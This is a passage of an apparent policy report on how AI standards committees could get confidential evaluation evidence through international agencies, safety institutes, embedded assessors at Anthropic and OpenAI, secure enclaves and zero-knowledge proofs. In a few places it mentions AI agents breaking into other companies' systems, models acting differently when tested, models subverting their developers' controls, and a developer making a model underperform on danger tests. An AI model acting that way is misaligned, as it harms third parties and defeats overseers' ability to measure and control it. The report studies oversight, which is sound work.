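| Only certain inspectors enter the most sensitive areas | One or two named assessors see the most dangerous results |

The limit on instruments is the cleverest because it lets inspectors check compliance with the treaty while learning almost nothing else about the factory's products. It works because the convention lists the chemicals that matter. An AI assessor would need a similarly clear list of tasks, but a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list.

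No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the managed access rules for these inspections have been tested only in exercises. Routine inspections of declared plants, which also protect trade secrets, have a much longer record.

### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits, with confidentiality rules much like those in the chemical weapons treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

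The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the protocol would have revealed too much to be safe, but not enough to deter cheating. Both complaints have some basis in biology. A vaccine plant can make a weapon and clean its equipment within days, so inspectors may find nothing. A company's most valuable secret may be the microbe itself, so even a tiny sample could give it away.

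Supporters of the protocol replied that companies had protected their secrets during practice visits in several countries. The United States also had secrets to protect. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory, which officials described as defensive research. Confidentiality rules can reassure a company that fears its competitors, but they do much less for a government that doesn't want inspectors to learn that a project exists.

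Frontier AI resembles biology more than chemistry here, because the sensitive fact is often the ability itself.

### Seismologists who started before the treaty

Another group of experts avoided most of these problems by sharing less sensitive data. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Governments did not agree to ban such tests until twenty years later.

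The group began with data that governments hardly minded sharing. In its first large trial, in 1984, countries mainly exchanged short lists of measurements, such as the time a tremor arrived. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. A third trial began in 1995 and grew into the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. The experts agreed on formats and procedures, and left each government to decide whether a tremor was an explosion.

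Seismologists' work on monitoring nuclear tests is the most encouraging precedent for AI standards, because rivals developed shared methods before they trusted one another. An equivalent AI group could run the same cyber tests on open-weight models in several countries, compare the scores and find out why they differ. Later it could try the method on closed models. But earthquakes give seismologists plenty of harmless data to practise on, and the physics of an explosion doesn't change. A test of AI models can be out of date within a year, so a group that took twenty years would be too slow to be useful. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network works, but the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

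### What would an international AI agency have to hold?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect and audit. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea the following month. In a Lawfare article about an "IAEA for AI", Wasil lists deliberate misuse by states among the dangers. To guard against such misuse, an agency would have to examine what governments do with AI, which is much more intrusive than helping to write a standard.

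The agency could hold fairly little secret information if it only set standards, mainly developers' test results and intelligence agencies' estimates of what attackers can already do. If it also checked compliance, its assessors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do when they examine sensitive designs.

A small collection is easier to guard, but encryption can't stop an employee from remembering that a model scored 75 and telling someone. Keeping scores secret therefore depends more on how many people see them, and how carefully those people are chosen, than on the computer system.

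International organisations have no police or security service to investigate applicants, so they depend on governments to vet them. The United States and China would probably both want to reject candidates they distrusted. If each rejected 60 per cent, independently of the other, only 16 per cent would remain, and the agency would need about 125 qualified applicants to fill 20 posts. Many of the best candidates would also have worked for a frontier developer, or hope to work for one. A five-year secrecy agreement would outlast the value of most test scores, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who had returned to a home country that welcomed the leak.

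The agency would also attract spies. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the chemical weapons organisation from a car parked near its headquarters in The Hague. An AI agency that held both American and Chinese results would be an even more tempting target, since either side could obtain the other's secrets by breaching a single organisation.

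### Could one leak end cooperation?

Suppose holders believe that the chance of a leak is 10 per cent, then raise their estimate to 50 per cent after one leak. In the ten-state example, the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 2.5, which is more than the 2 units that the holder gains. Every holder in that position would stop sharing at once, including those whose own secrets were safe. The United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s did not last long after newspapers reported that the United States had used it for spying.

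Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept submitting their declarations after a leak, because the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges them to. In 2019 an internal OPCW document about a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma became public, and an inquiry found that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules. Russia and Syria used the document to attack the organisation's findings.

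An AI agency that relied on voluntary contributions would be much more fragile. It could start with older or less sensitive results, so that an early leak would do the holders little harm and would reveal where the agency's procedures were weak.

### A standard has to be published

The nuclear and chemical agencies mostly check whether somebody has broken a rule, so they can publish a verdict and keep the evidence secret. A standards committee has to publish the rule, and delegates will want to know the reasons for any number in it. If the agency told them to set a cyber threshold at 60 without explaining why, they would be in the same position as the delegates who received unexplained ciphers from the NSA.

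Publishing averages instead of individual results would help, but averages protect secrets poorly when there are few developers, and frontier AI has only a handful. If the agency reports that two unreleased models scored 60 on average, a developer whose model scored 45 can work out that its rival's scored 75. If the average covered ten developers' models, that developer could work out only the total for the other nine.

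The agency could instead answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether any model below a proposed limit had completed an intrusion from start to finish. The committee would learn whether its limit was too high without seeing a score. But if delegates could ask whether a particular model scored above any number they chose, seven answers would be enough to find its exact whole-number score between 0 and 100. The agency would have to limit the number of questions and refuse those about a single model.

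AI developers also have less incentive to share than the states in Carnegie and Carson's nuclear study, which mostly gained by exposing somebody else. A developer that gives its own results to a standards body exposes no one else and may help write a rule that it fails to meet. Confidentiality makes sharing less risky but doesn't create a reason to share, so the nuclear results probably overstate what a similar system would achieve for standards.

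IBM and the NSA left the numbers in DES unexplained for decades. An agency could avoid this by promising from the start to publish the cyber scores behind a threshold after a year, by which time open-weight models will probably have caught up. The committee would have to trust the threshold at first, but it could check the agency's work well before the standard's first five-year revision. Biological results might have to stay secret for much longer, and for those the committee would have little to rely on except the agency's reputation.

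## Can testing institutes and independent assessors pass on what standards need?

Nobody has yet set up an international agency for AI, but several organisations already see some of the developers' secrets. Government institutes test models before release, and staff from a non-profit now work inside Anthropic's offices. Any of them could examine the sensitive material for a standards committee and give the drafters only test methods, a proposed threshold and conclusions. The developer would then have to trust one organisation instead of every delegate, and the committee would no longer have to take the developer's word for its models' scores.

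Thurnherr suggests that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident with foreign institutes by default. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, once a model is on sale, the results of its pre-release tests. They would keep results from unreleased models at home or share them only with trusted allies. Thurnherr also separates evidence about how likely a harm is, which experts can discuss together, from the choice of a risk threshold, which each country might rightly want to make for itself. An intermediary can tell a committee what models scoring above 60 can do, but it has no special authority on how much danger is acceptable.

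### From a test result to a clause

Suppose that in the cyber example an institute's testers, rather than the developer, discover that models scoring above about 60 with twenty tries per task, such as the unreleased one at 75, can complete an intrusion. A committee could base a clause on that finding, but several people can block or weaken the finding first.

Testers depend on the developer for access to the model. The developer can refuse, supply a version with the safeguards still on, or allow three days of testing instead of three weeks. If the testers have time for only one try per task, the model might score 40, and they would have nothing to report.

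The developer is then the first to read the draft. It may ask the testers to remove the score, which would interest rivals, and the description of the tools they used, which shows how to get more out of a model. The finding may be reduced to "recent models can complete some intrusions". A government institute also has to clear the text with security officials, who may refuse to release any number close to their own classified threshold.

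Whatever information is left goes to a national delegation, which has to persuade the committee. Other delegates will ask where the number came from, and a delegate whose country has a model at 65 has a reason to keep asking. The easiest compromise is a clause that requires developers to assess cyber capability and apply "proportionate" safeguards but sets no measurable requirement.

If each of these five stages (access, testing, the developer's review, official clearance and the committee) has an 80 per cent chance of leaving the finding usable, it will still be usable after all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Guaranteeing access would raise that to 41 per cent. Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about access, but on these invented numbers the other four stages together matter more.

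### The British and American institutes

Neither Britain's AISI nor America's CAISI has a legal right to see a company's models. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament sets out its powers. CAISI relies on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

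The institutes have sometimes shared a lot of technical detail. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published their methods along with the results. The o1 model solved 45 per cent of 40 public cyber tasks, and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. Standards drafters could use a report like that almost directly, because it names the tasks and explains how the testers ran them.

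In other cases the developer publishes the findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that both governments' institutes had helped to test its o3 model, and that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A committee that relies on the system card therefore gets OpenAI's account of the institutes' findings, and OpenAI decides what is possible and relevant to include.

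American law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. This reassures companies, but it gives CAISI's staff a reason to leave anything that might be a trade secret out of their reports. Open-weight models don't raise this problem, so a committee that used only the institutes' published reports could learn more about Kimi K3.1 Pro than about its American rivals.

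### Joint tests across borders

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

By the middle of 2025 the network had run three joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers began with a pilot on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The pilot covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.

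Singapore then led an exercise in which nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. How well the safeguards worked varied by language and type of harm. The testers also found that an AI model used as a grader did not always agree with human graders, and that translators needed to adapt prompts to local culture.

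The next exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants used public tasks and said they were mainly studying problems in how to test agents, rather than the models' scores.

Findings about test methods are ideal for standards because committees can use them without any developer losing anything. For example, a committee that learns that an automatic grader is unreliable in some languages can require human checks. Singapore has also proposed the ISO/IEC standard on testing generative AI, so its testers' experience could reach a draft fairly directly. But the exercises used public tasks and mostly open models, so participants didn't have to trust each other with secrets. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can agree on how to test, but almost no evidence that they would share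 an unreleased model's score.

### METR inside Anthropic

Government institutes have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by questioning the model. Models may also notice they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had an interest in this argument because it wanted the embedded role itself, and OpenAI gave it a version of that role seven weeks later. Its point about internal use is still strong, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while OpenAI was running them itself.

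An *embedded assessor* works inside the company it assesses. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the OpenAI incident. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic may require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

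Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a plan in which evaluators see the safety information that the company withholds for security or commercial reasons, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was a test of how much evidence an independent assessor could pass on. METR estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the trend that worried the directors of Britain's AISI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

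Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

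Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Standards drafters would have an even harder time than the MPs. Suppose they wanted a clause requiring developers to notify the authorities once AI has doubled the speed of their research. The drafters can learn from METR's conclusion that a doubling is realistic. But they also have to define the speed of research and explain how to measure it, and the redactions probably cover much of the information that would help.

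METR's access has nevertheless produced facts that outsiders would not otherwise have. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Under a clause that set the notification threshold at two, that choice of words could determine whether a developer had to notify anyone.

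METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review, in which it anticipated changes to the report.

Redactions can be much lighter. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so that it could assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference. An assessor can describe an agent's misbehaviour without revealing how the company trains its models, but a report on the speed of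 a company's research is largely about how the company trains them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Each works on a narrower question than METR does at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess |
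| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Its own findings |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A report covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

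Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence for that finding. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

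Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. For six weeks, these staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI turned down. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models, which are the ones standards committees know least about.

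Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

The initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a committee will learn very little from them about where to set a cyber threshold. They could be more useful for a standard on how developers monitor their own models. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors miss some kinds of misbehaviour, a committee could require developers to test for them without knowing how OpenAI's monitors work.

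### Is a verdict enough without the evidence?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that standards can be based on an assessor's verdict. She works at METR but was giving her own views.

She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Drafters first need much more evidence about what companies do and how well it works. She wants assessors to publish enough of this evidence for outside scientists to form their own views, which would also help people tell a good assessor from an overly friendly one. She accepts that redactions prevent complete openness, and her own team withheld its prompts and code when it investigated the OpenAI incident.

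Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different approach, in which developers state safety claims and assessors try to verify or falsify them. Verdicts on precise claims could be useful to a committee. If a developer claimed that its monitors catch 95 per cent of attempts to disable them, and an assessor measured 70 per cent, drafters would learn of the shortfall without seeing any of the attempts. But developers would have to make claims that precise, and Cotra says that no company's public claims adequately cover the important questions.

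Drafters probably need more evidence for a threshold than for a test method. Other testers can try a method themselves on an open-weight model, but a threshold depends on judgements that drafters cannot repeat.

### Companies that share with one another

Developers could also exchange information directly. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Only members receive this information, though the Forum makes general reports available to others, such as its work on thresholds.

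Cotra says people have tried to share evidence privately between AI companies and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Researchers mostly learn about their competitors' safety work from published papers, system cards and risk reports, which rarely contain enough detail for others to copy the work.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is more ambitious. The three companies had been discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

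The lack of oversight is an important difference from the American stockbrokers' regulator that OpenAI named as a model. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join that body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

A body without such a supervisor may write rules that suit its founders. If their best models score 70, 72 and 75 on the cyber test, they could set the limit at 80 and not have to change any of those models this year. They could also require a testing programme that costs $20 million, which they can afford and a new competitor can't. Outsiders would struggle to object to either rule, because the founders would hold the evidence.

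Industries have sometimes policed themselves well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute that inspects their plants and shares the lessons among them, while keeping each plant's rating from the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited the institute with improvements, partly because every utility knew that another company's accident could ruin its business. AI developers have a similar fear. But the utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they lost little by teaching one another, and a government regulator could step in if the institute failed.

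### Access that a company can take back

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

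The White House interrupted British testing in September 2026, which showed that assessors' access is fragile. If a company expelled its assessors, people would notice and draw conclusions. It could more easily limit their access by granting fewer requests or redacting a little more each time. The best protection against this is the assessors' right to describe the limits on their work, but that only helps if someone who reads the description can respond.

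METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It also belongs to a consortium run by NIST, works with Britain's AISI and advises the European AI Office. If these organisations all sent experts to the same committee, its members might think they were hearing several independent opinions when much of the evidence came from METR. Thurnherr warns of a similar "monoculture" among institutes that share too much of their research.

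An assessor that works with several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says its confidentiality system sorts information into six levels and has staff refer to unreleased models by code names.

Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential, but they work for agencies that also write banking rules, so their knowledge can shape a rule without anyone publishing it. METR's staff don't work for such an agency, so they can influence a standard only through what Anthropic lets them publish or through general advice that doesn't reveal what they saw.

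### Has goodwill achieved more than compulsion would have?

Defenders of voluntary access argue that a law would have given testers less. Companies forced to give access tend to send lawyers and supply the minimum, whereas willing companies let testers talk to engineers and switch safeguards off. A law drafted in 2024 might well have required tests of finished models, an approach Apollo now considers inadequate. In early 2026, four companies showed METR their internal models and raw reasoning without any law requiring it.

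This is a reasonable account of what the most cooperative companies have done, but nobody can observe what they would have done under a law. Some of them may have given access partly because they expected legislation and hoped to influence it. Compulsory access can also be deep, as it is in bank supervision.

The larger weakness is that voluntary access leaves out developers who decline. METR's exercise in early 2026 included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Such gaps matter more for setting a threshold than for reporting on one company's safety practices, because drafters can set a threshold only by comparing many models. If the developers with the weakest safeguards decline, the committee will base the threshold on the companies that least need it.

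## Can a developer prove a claim without revealing the information behind it?

An assessor can vouch for a developer's results only if the developer lets the assessor see its secrets, and some developers refuse. Engineers are therefore working on ways for a developer to prove a single narrow claim to outsiders while revealing almost nothing else.

Suppose an institute has a cyber test on which models scoring 60 or more count as dangerous, and a developer wants to show that its unreleased model scores below 60. The developer won't share the model's weights, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The institute keeps the test questions secret because some of them might help an attacker, and because the developer could train the model to fail them.

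In an ordinary test, one side has to reveal its information to the other. If the institute sends its questions over the internet, they arrive on the developer's computers in readable form. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the institute can't check whether it has, and the developer could keep them by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

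### Running the test in a secure enclave

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without exposing its contents to the machine's operator. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key.

1. The developer and the institute agree on the software that will run the test and on its only permitted output, "below 60" or "not below 60".
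2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip computes a *hash* of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and signs it.
3. Each side compares the signed hash with the one it expects, and goes ahead only if they match.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the institute sends the encrypted questions. The enclave hashes both. This commits the developer to one model, because any other would have a different hash.
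5. The enclave puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
6. The chip signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test and the software. The enclave shuts down and destroys the temporary key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the signed statement in a public log. Customers who later used the model through another enclave could compare hashes to confirm that it was the one the company had tested.

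Agreeing on the software is hard because the code that runs a frontier model is itself a trade secret. If the institute can't read the code, it can't rule out a hidden line that copies the questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code while a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, because that function can't send data anywhere.

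### Whom both sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If a signing key leaks, whoever has it can sign a false result on an ordinary computer. Trask and colleagues say that the machine's operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee, but this looks too optimistic. In October 2025 American researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so it would be safer to run the test in a locked room that belongs to someone else.

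Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves on several manufacturers' chips, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one enclave.

Trust is even harder to establish between frontier states. The trials so far have used chips from American companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, so a Chinese developer would have to believe that the US government had not obtained a key from any of them.

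### What enclaves cost

The protection itself can use little computing power. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on recent NVIDIA chips with careful configuration, and 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. They work at Confidential.ai, so they have some interest in reporting a low figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) finds that the loss shrinks as a chip handles longer inputs and more requests at once.

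These figures are a big improvement on the 2025 prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues. That prototype ran on ordinary processors, which made each word of output about 22 times as expensive as on an AI chip, and the enclave roughly doubled that cost. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still said that confidential testing had to become significantly more efficient before it would be viable for frontier systems.

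Model size is now the main technical obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Every chip would have to run as an enclave and encrypt its traffic with the others.

### Two pilots with security institutes

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working on data without seeing it, ran the first practical trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the harmless substitutes used for the secrets: GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which the computers needed 71 seconds. People spent the rest proposing, reading and approving code. The model's design was visible throughout, so the trial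 protected less than a real developer would demand.

The second trial used real secrets. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. The questions covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested the model for harmful content in a local context. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google says the method will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

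The guarantee was weaker than the design allows. Google could not easily rewrite the model's software using only public functions, so AVERI agreed to let Google run code that nobody outside the company could fully inspect. The enclave was on Google's cloud, and a Google service checked the chip's signature. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google not to access its questions. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all this. They report no scores, so the trial shows that two organisations can agree to such a test but provides no information about the model.

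The questions were also single prompts. In a realistic cyber test, the model spends hours attacking a simulated network, and the network and the tools would need protection too. Nobody has yet published a trial of that kind.

Standards bodies may see some of the results. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar methods, and expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

### The same claim as a zero-knowledge proof

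A *zero-knowledge proof* uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics instead of a chip.

A toy model with two secret weights, *w*₁ = 4 and *w*₂ = 5, shows the idea. The model takes a pair of numbers as a question, multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, and adds the results. For the question (3, 2), the answer is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22.

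Before seeing any question, the developer publishes a *commitment* to each weight:

*C* = *g*ʷ*h*ʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public, and *r* is a random number that only the developer knows. The random number hides the weight. The developer can't later claim a different weight without solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be infeasible on ordinary computers. When the question arrives, anyone can combine the two commitments:

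*C*₁³ × *C*₂² = *g*^(3*w*₁ + 2*w*₂) × *h*^(3*r*₁ + 2*r*₂)

This is a commitment to the answer. The developer reveals the answer, 22, and the combined random number, 3*r*₁ + 2*r*₂. The institute substitutes both numbers into the right-hand side and checks that the two sides match. It now knows that the committed weights give 22, but it can't tell what the weights are, because many pairs would give the same answer.

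If the institute then asks (1, 1) and gets 9, it can solve for both weights from the two answers, even though the proofs leaked nothing. A real model has far too many weights for this algebra, but a proof still can't hide what the answers reveal. The developer can limit what it reveals by proving only that its total score is below 60.

Proofs for real models have to cover billions of multiplications, along with steps that aren't simple arithmetic. Those other steps are checked against public lookup tables. For the multiplications, the proof treats each array of numbers as a polynomial and checks it at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false claim almost certainly fails the check.

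*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full procedure. The auditor fixes the scoring rule, and the developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses and sends the questions only after that commitment. The developer computes the score and a proof, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second.

The developer can't adapt the model to the test, because it has already committed to the weights. But it sees the questions, so the institute needs new ones for the next model and should avoid any that are dangerous in themselves. This kind of zero-knowledge proof therefore meets only half of the original requirement, because it protects the developer's secrets but not the institute's. Cryptographers can also hide both sides' secrets without an enclave, but this takes much more computation.

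### How long the proofs take

South and colleagues (2024) proposed zero-knowledge certificates for benchmark scores, and the technique has since become much faster. The table gives recent measurements. The figures for FlashProve, an Anthropic system, come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system.

| System | Parameters | What the run covered | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
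|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens (words or parts of words), adding up separately timed steps | 131 seconds | Yes, in the full design |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, checking one token of each answer | 223 seconds | Yes |

FlashProve takes about 9.3 seconds per prompt on one chip. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one token, so proving the answers to 1,000 such questions would take about 2.6 hours. That is practical, even though *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

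Proving the result of a test of real break-ins would take much longer. If the test has 50 tasks with 20 tries each, and each try takes 100,000 tokens, the total is 100 million tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, the proof would need between 23 days and almost three years of machine time. A developer could spread the work over many machines, but few would do so voluntarily.

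Checking a random sample of the calculation takes less computation than checking all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to a record of the whole run and then reveal a few randomly chosen paths through it. *Seal, Then Sample* applied a different form of sampling to a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run. Sampling is good at catching a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because most of the calculation will then be wrong. But a developer that wants a low score on a danger test might need to change only a few tokens, for instance to make the model give up at the right moment. Song says his own sampling system does not guarantee to catch such small changes.

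Another weakness is that most of these proofs cover an integer copy of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with the software and the number of requests processed together. Sable's integer copy of one model chose a different next token from the original 13.7 per cent of the time. Its scores on two standard tests fell by only 0.6 and 1.4 points, but a drop of 1.4 points could let a model that scores 61 pass a test with a maximum allowed score of 60. The limit would need a margin to allow for this difference.

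For the secret cyber test, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the institute see the weights? | No | No |
| Does the developer see the questions? | No | Yes, after committing to the weights |
| What both sides must trust | The chip maker, the software and the machine's physical security | The mathematics and the proving software |
| Extra computing | A few per cent when well configured | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times |
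| Largest real use so far | A small commercial model | A 400-billion-parameter open-weight model |

Today, an enclave is the better choice for a secret test, but a zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when the questions are public and the two sides can't agree on which chip to trust.

### Chips that record how they were used

Neither method rules out that the developer has a second, stronger model. Some proposals would therefore have AI chips keep signed records of all their work. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China in which a joint secretariat would compare such records with a count of each country's chips. If the two didn't match, the secretariat would request managed access for human inspectors.

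Suppose the developer says that a group of chips spent March training the model it tested. At regular intervals the chips would hash the model's weights and sign the result. A verifier would later choose some intervals at random, and a protected computer would repeat the training for each one and check that the resulting weights matched the next hash. If the developer had faked a tenth of the intervals, 50 random checks would find at least one fake with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent.

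Repeating the work means storing sensitive data, which somebody could steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier choose from a list of hashes without seeing the data behind them, so the company has to keep only the chosen samples. Rounding is also a problem, because even an honest repetition may not give exactly the same numbers.

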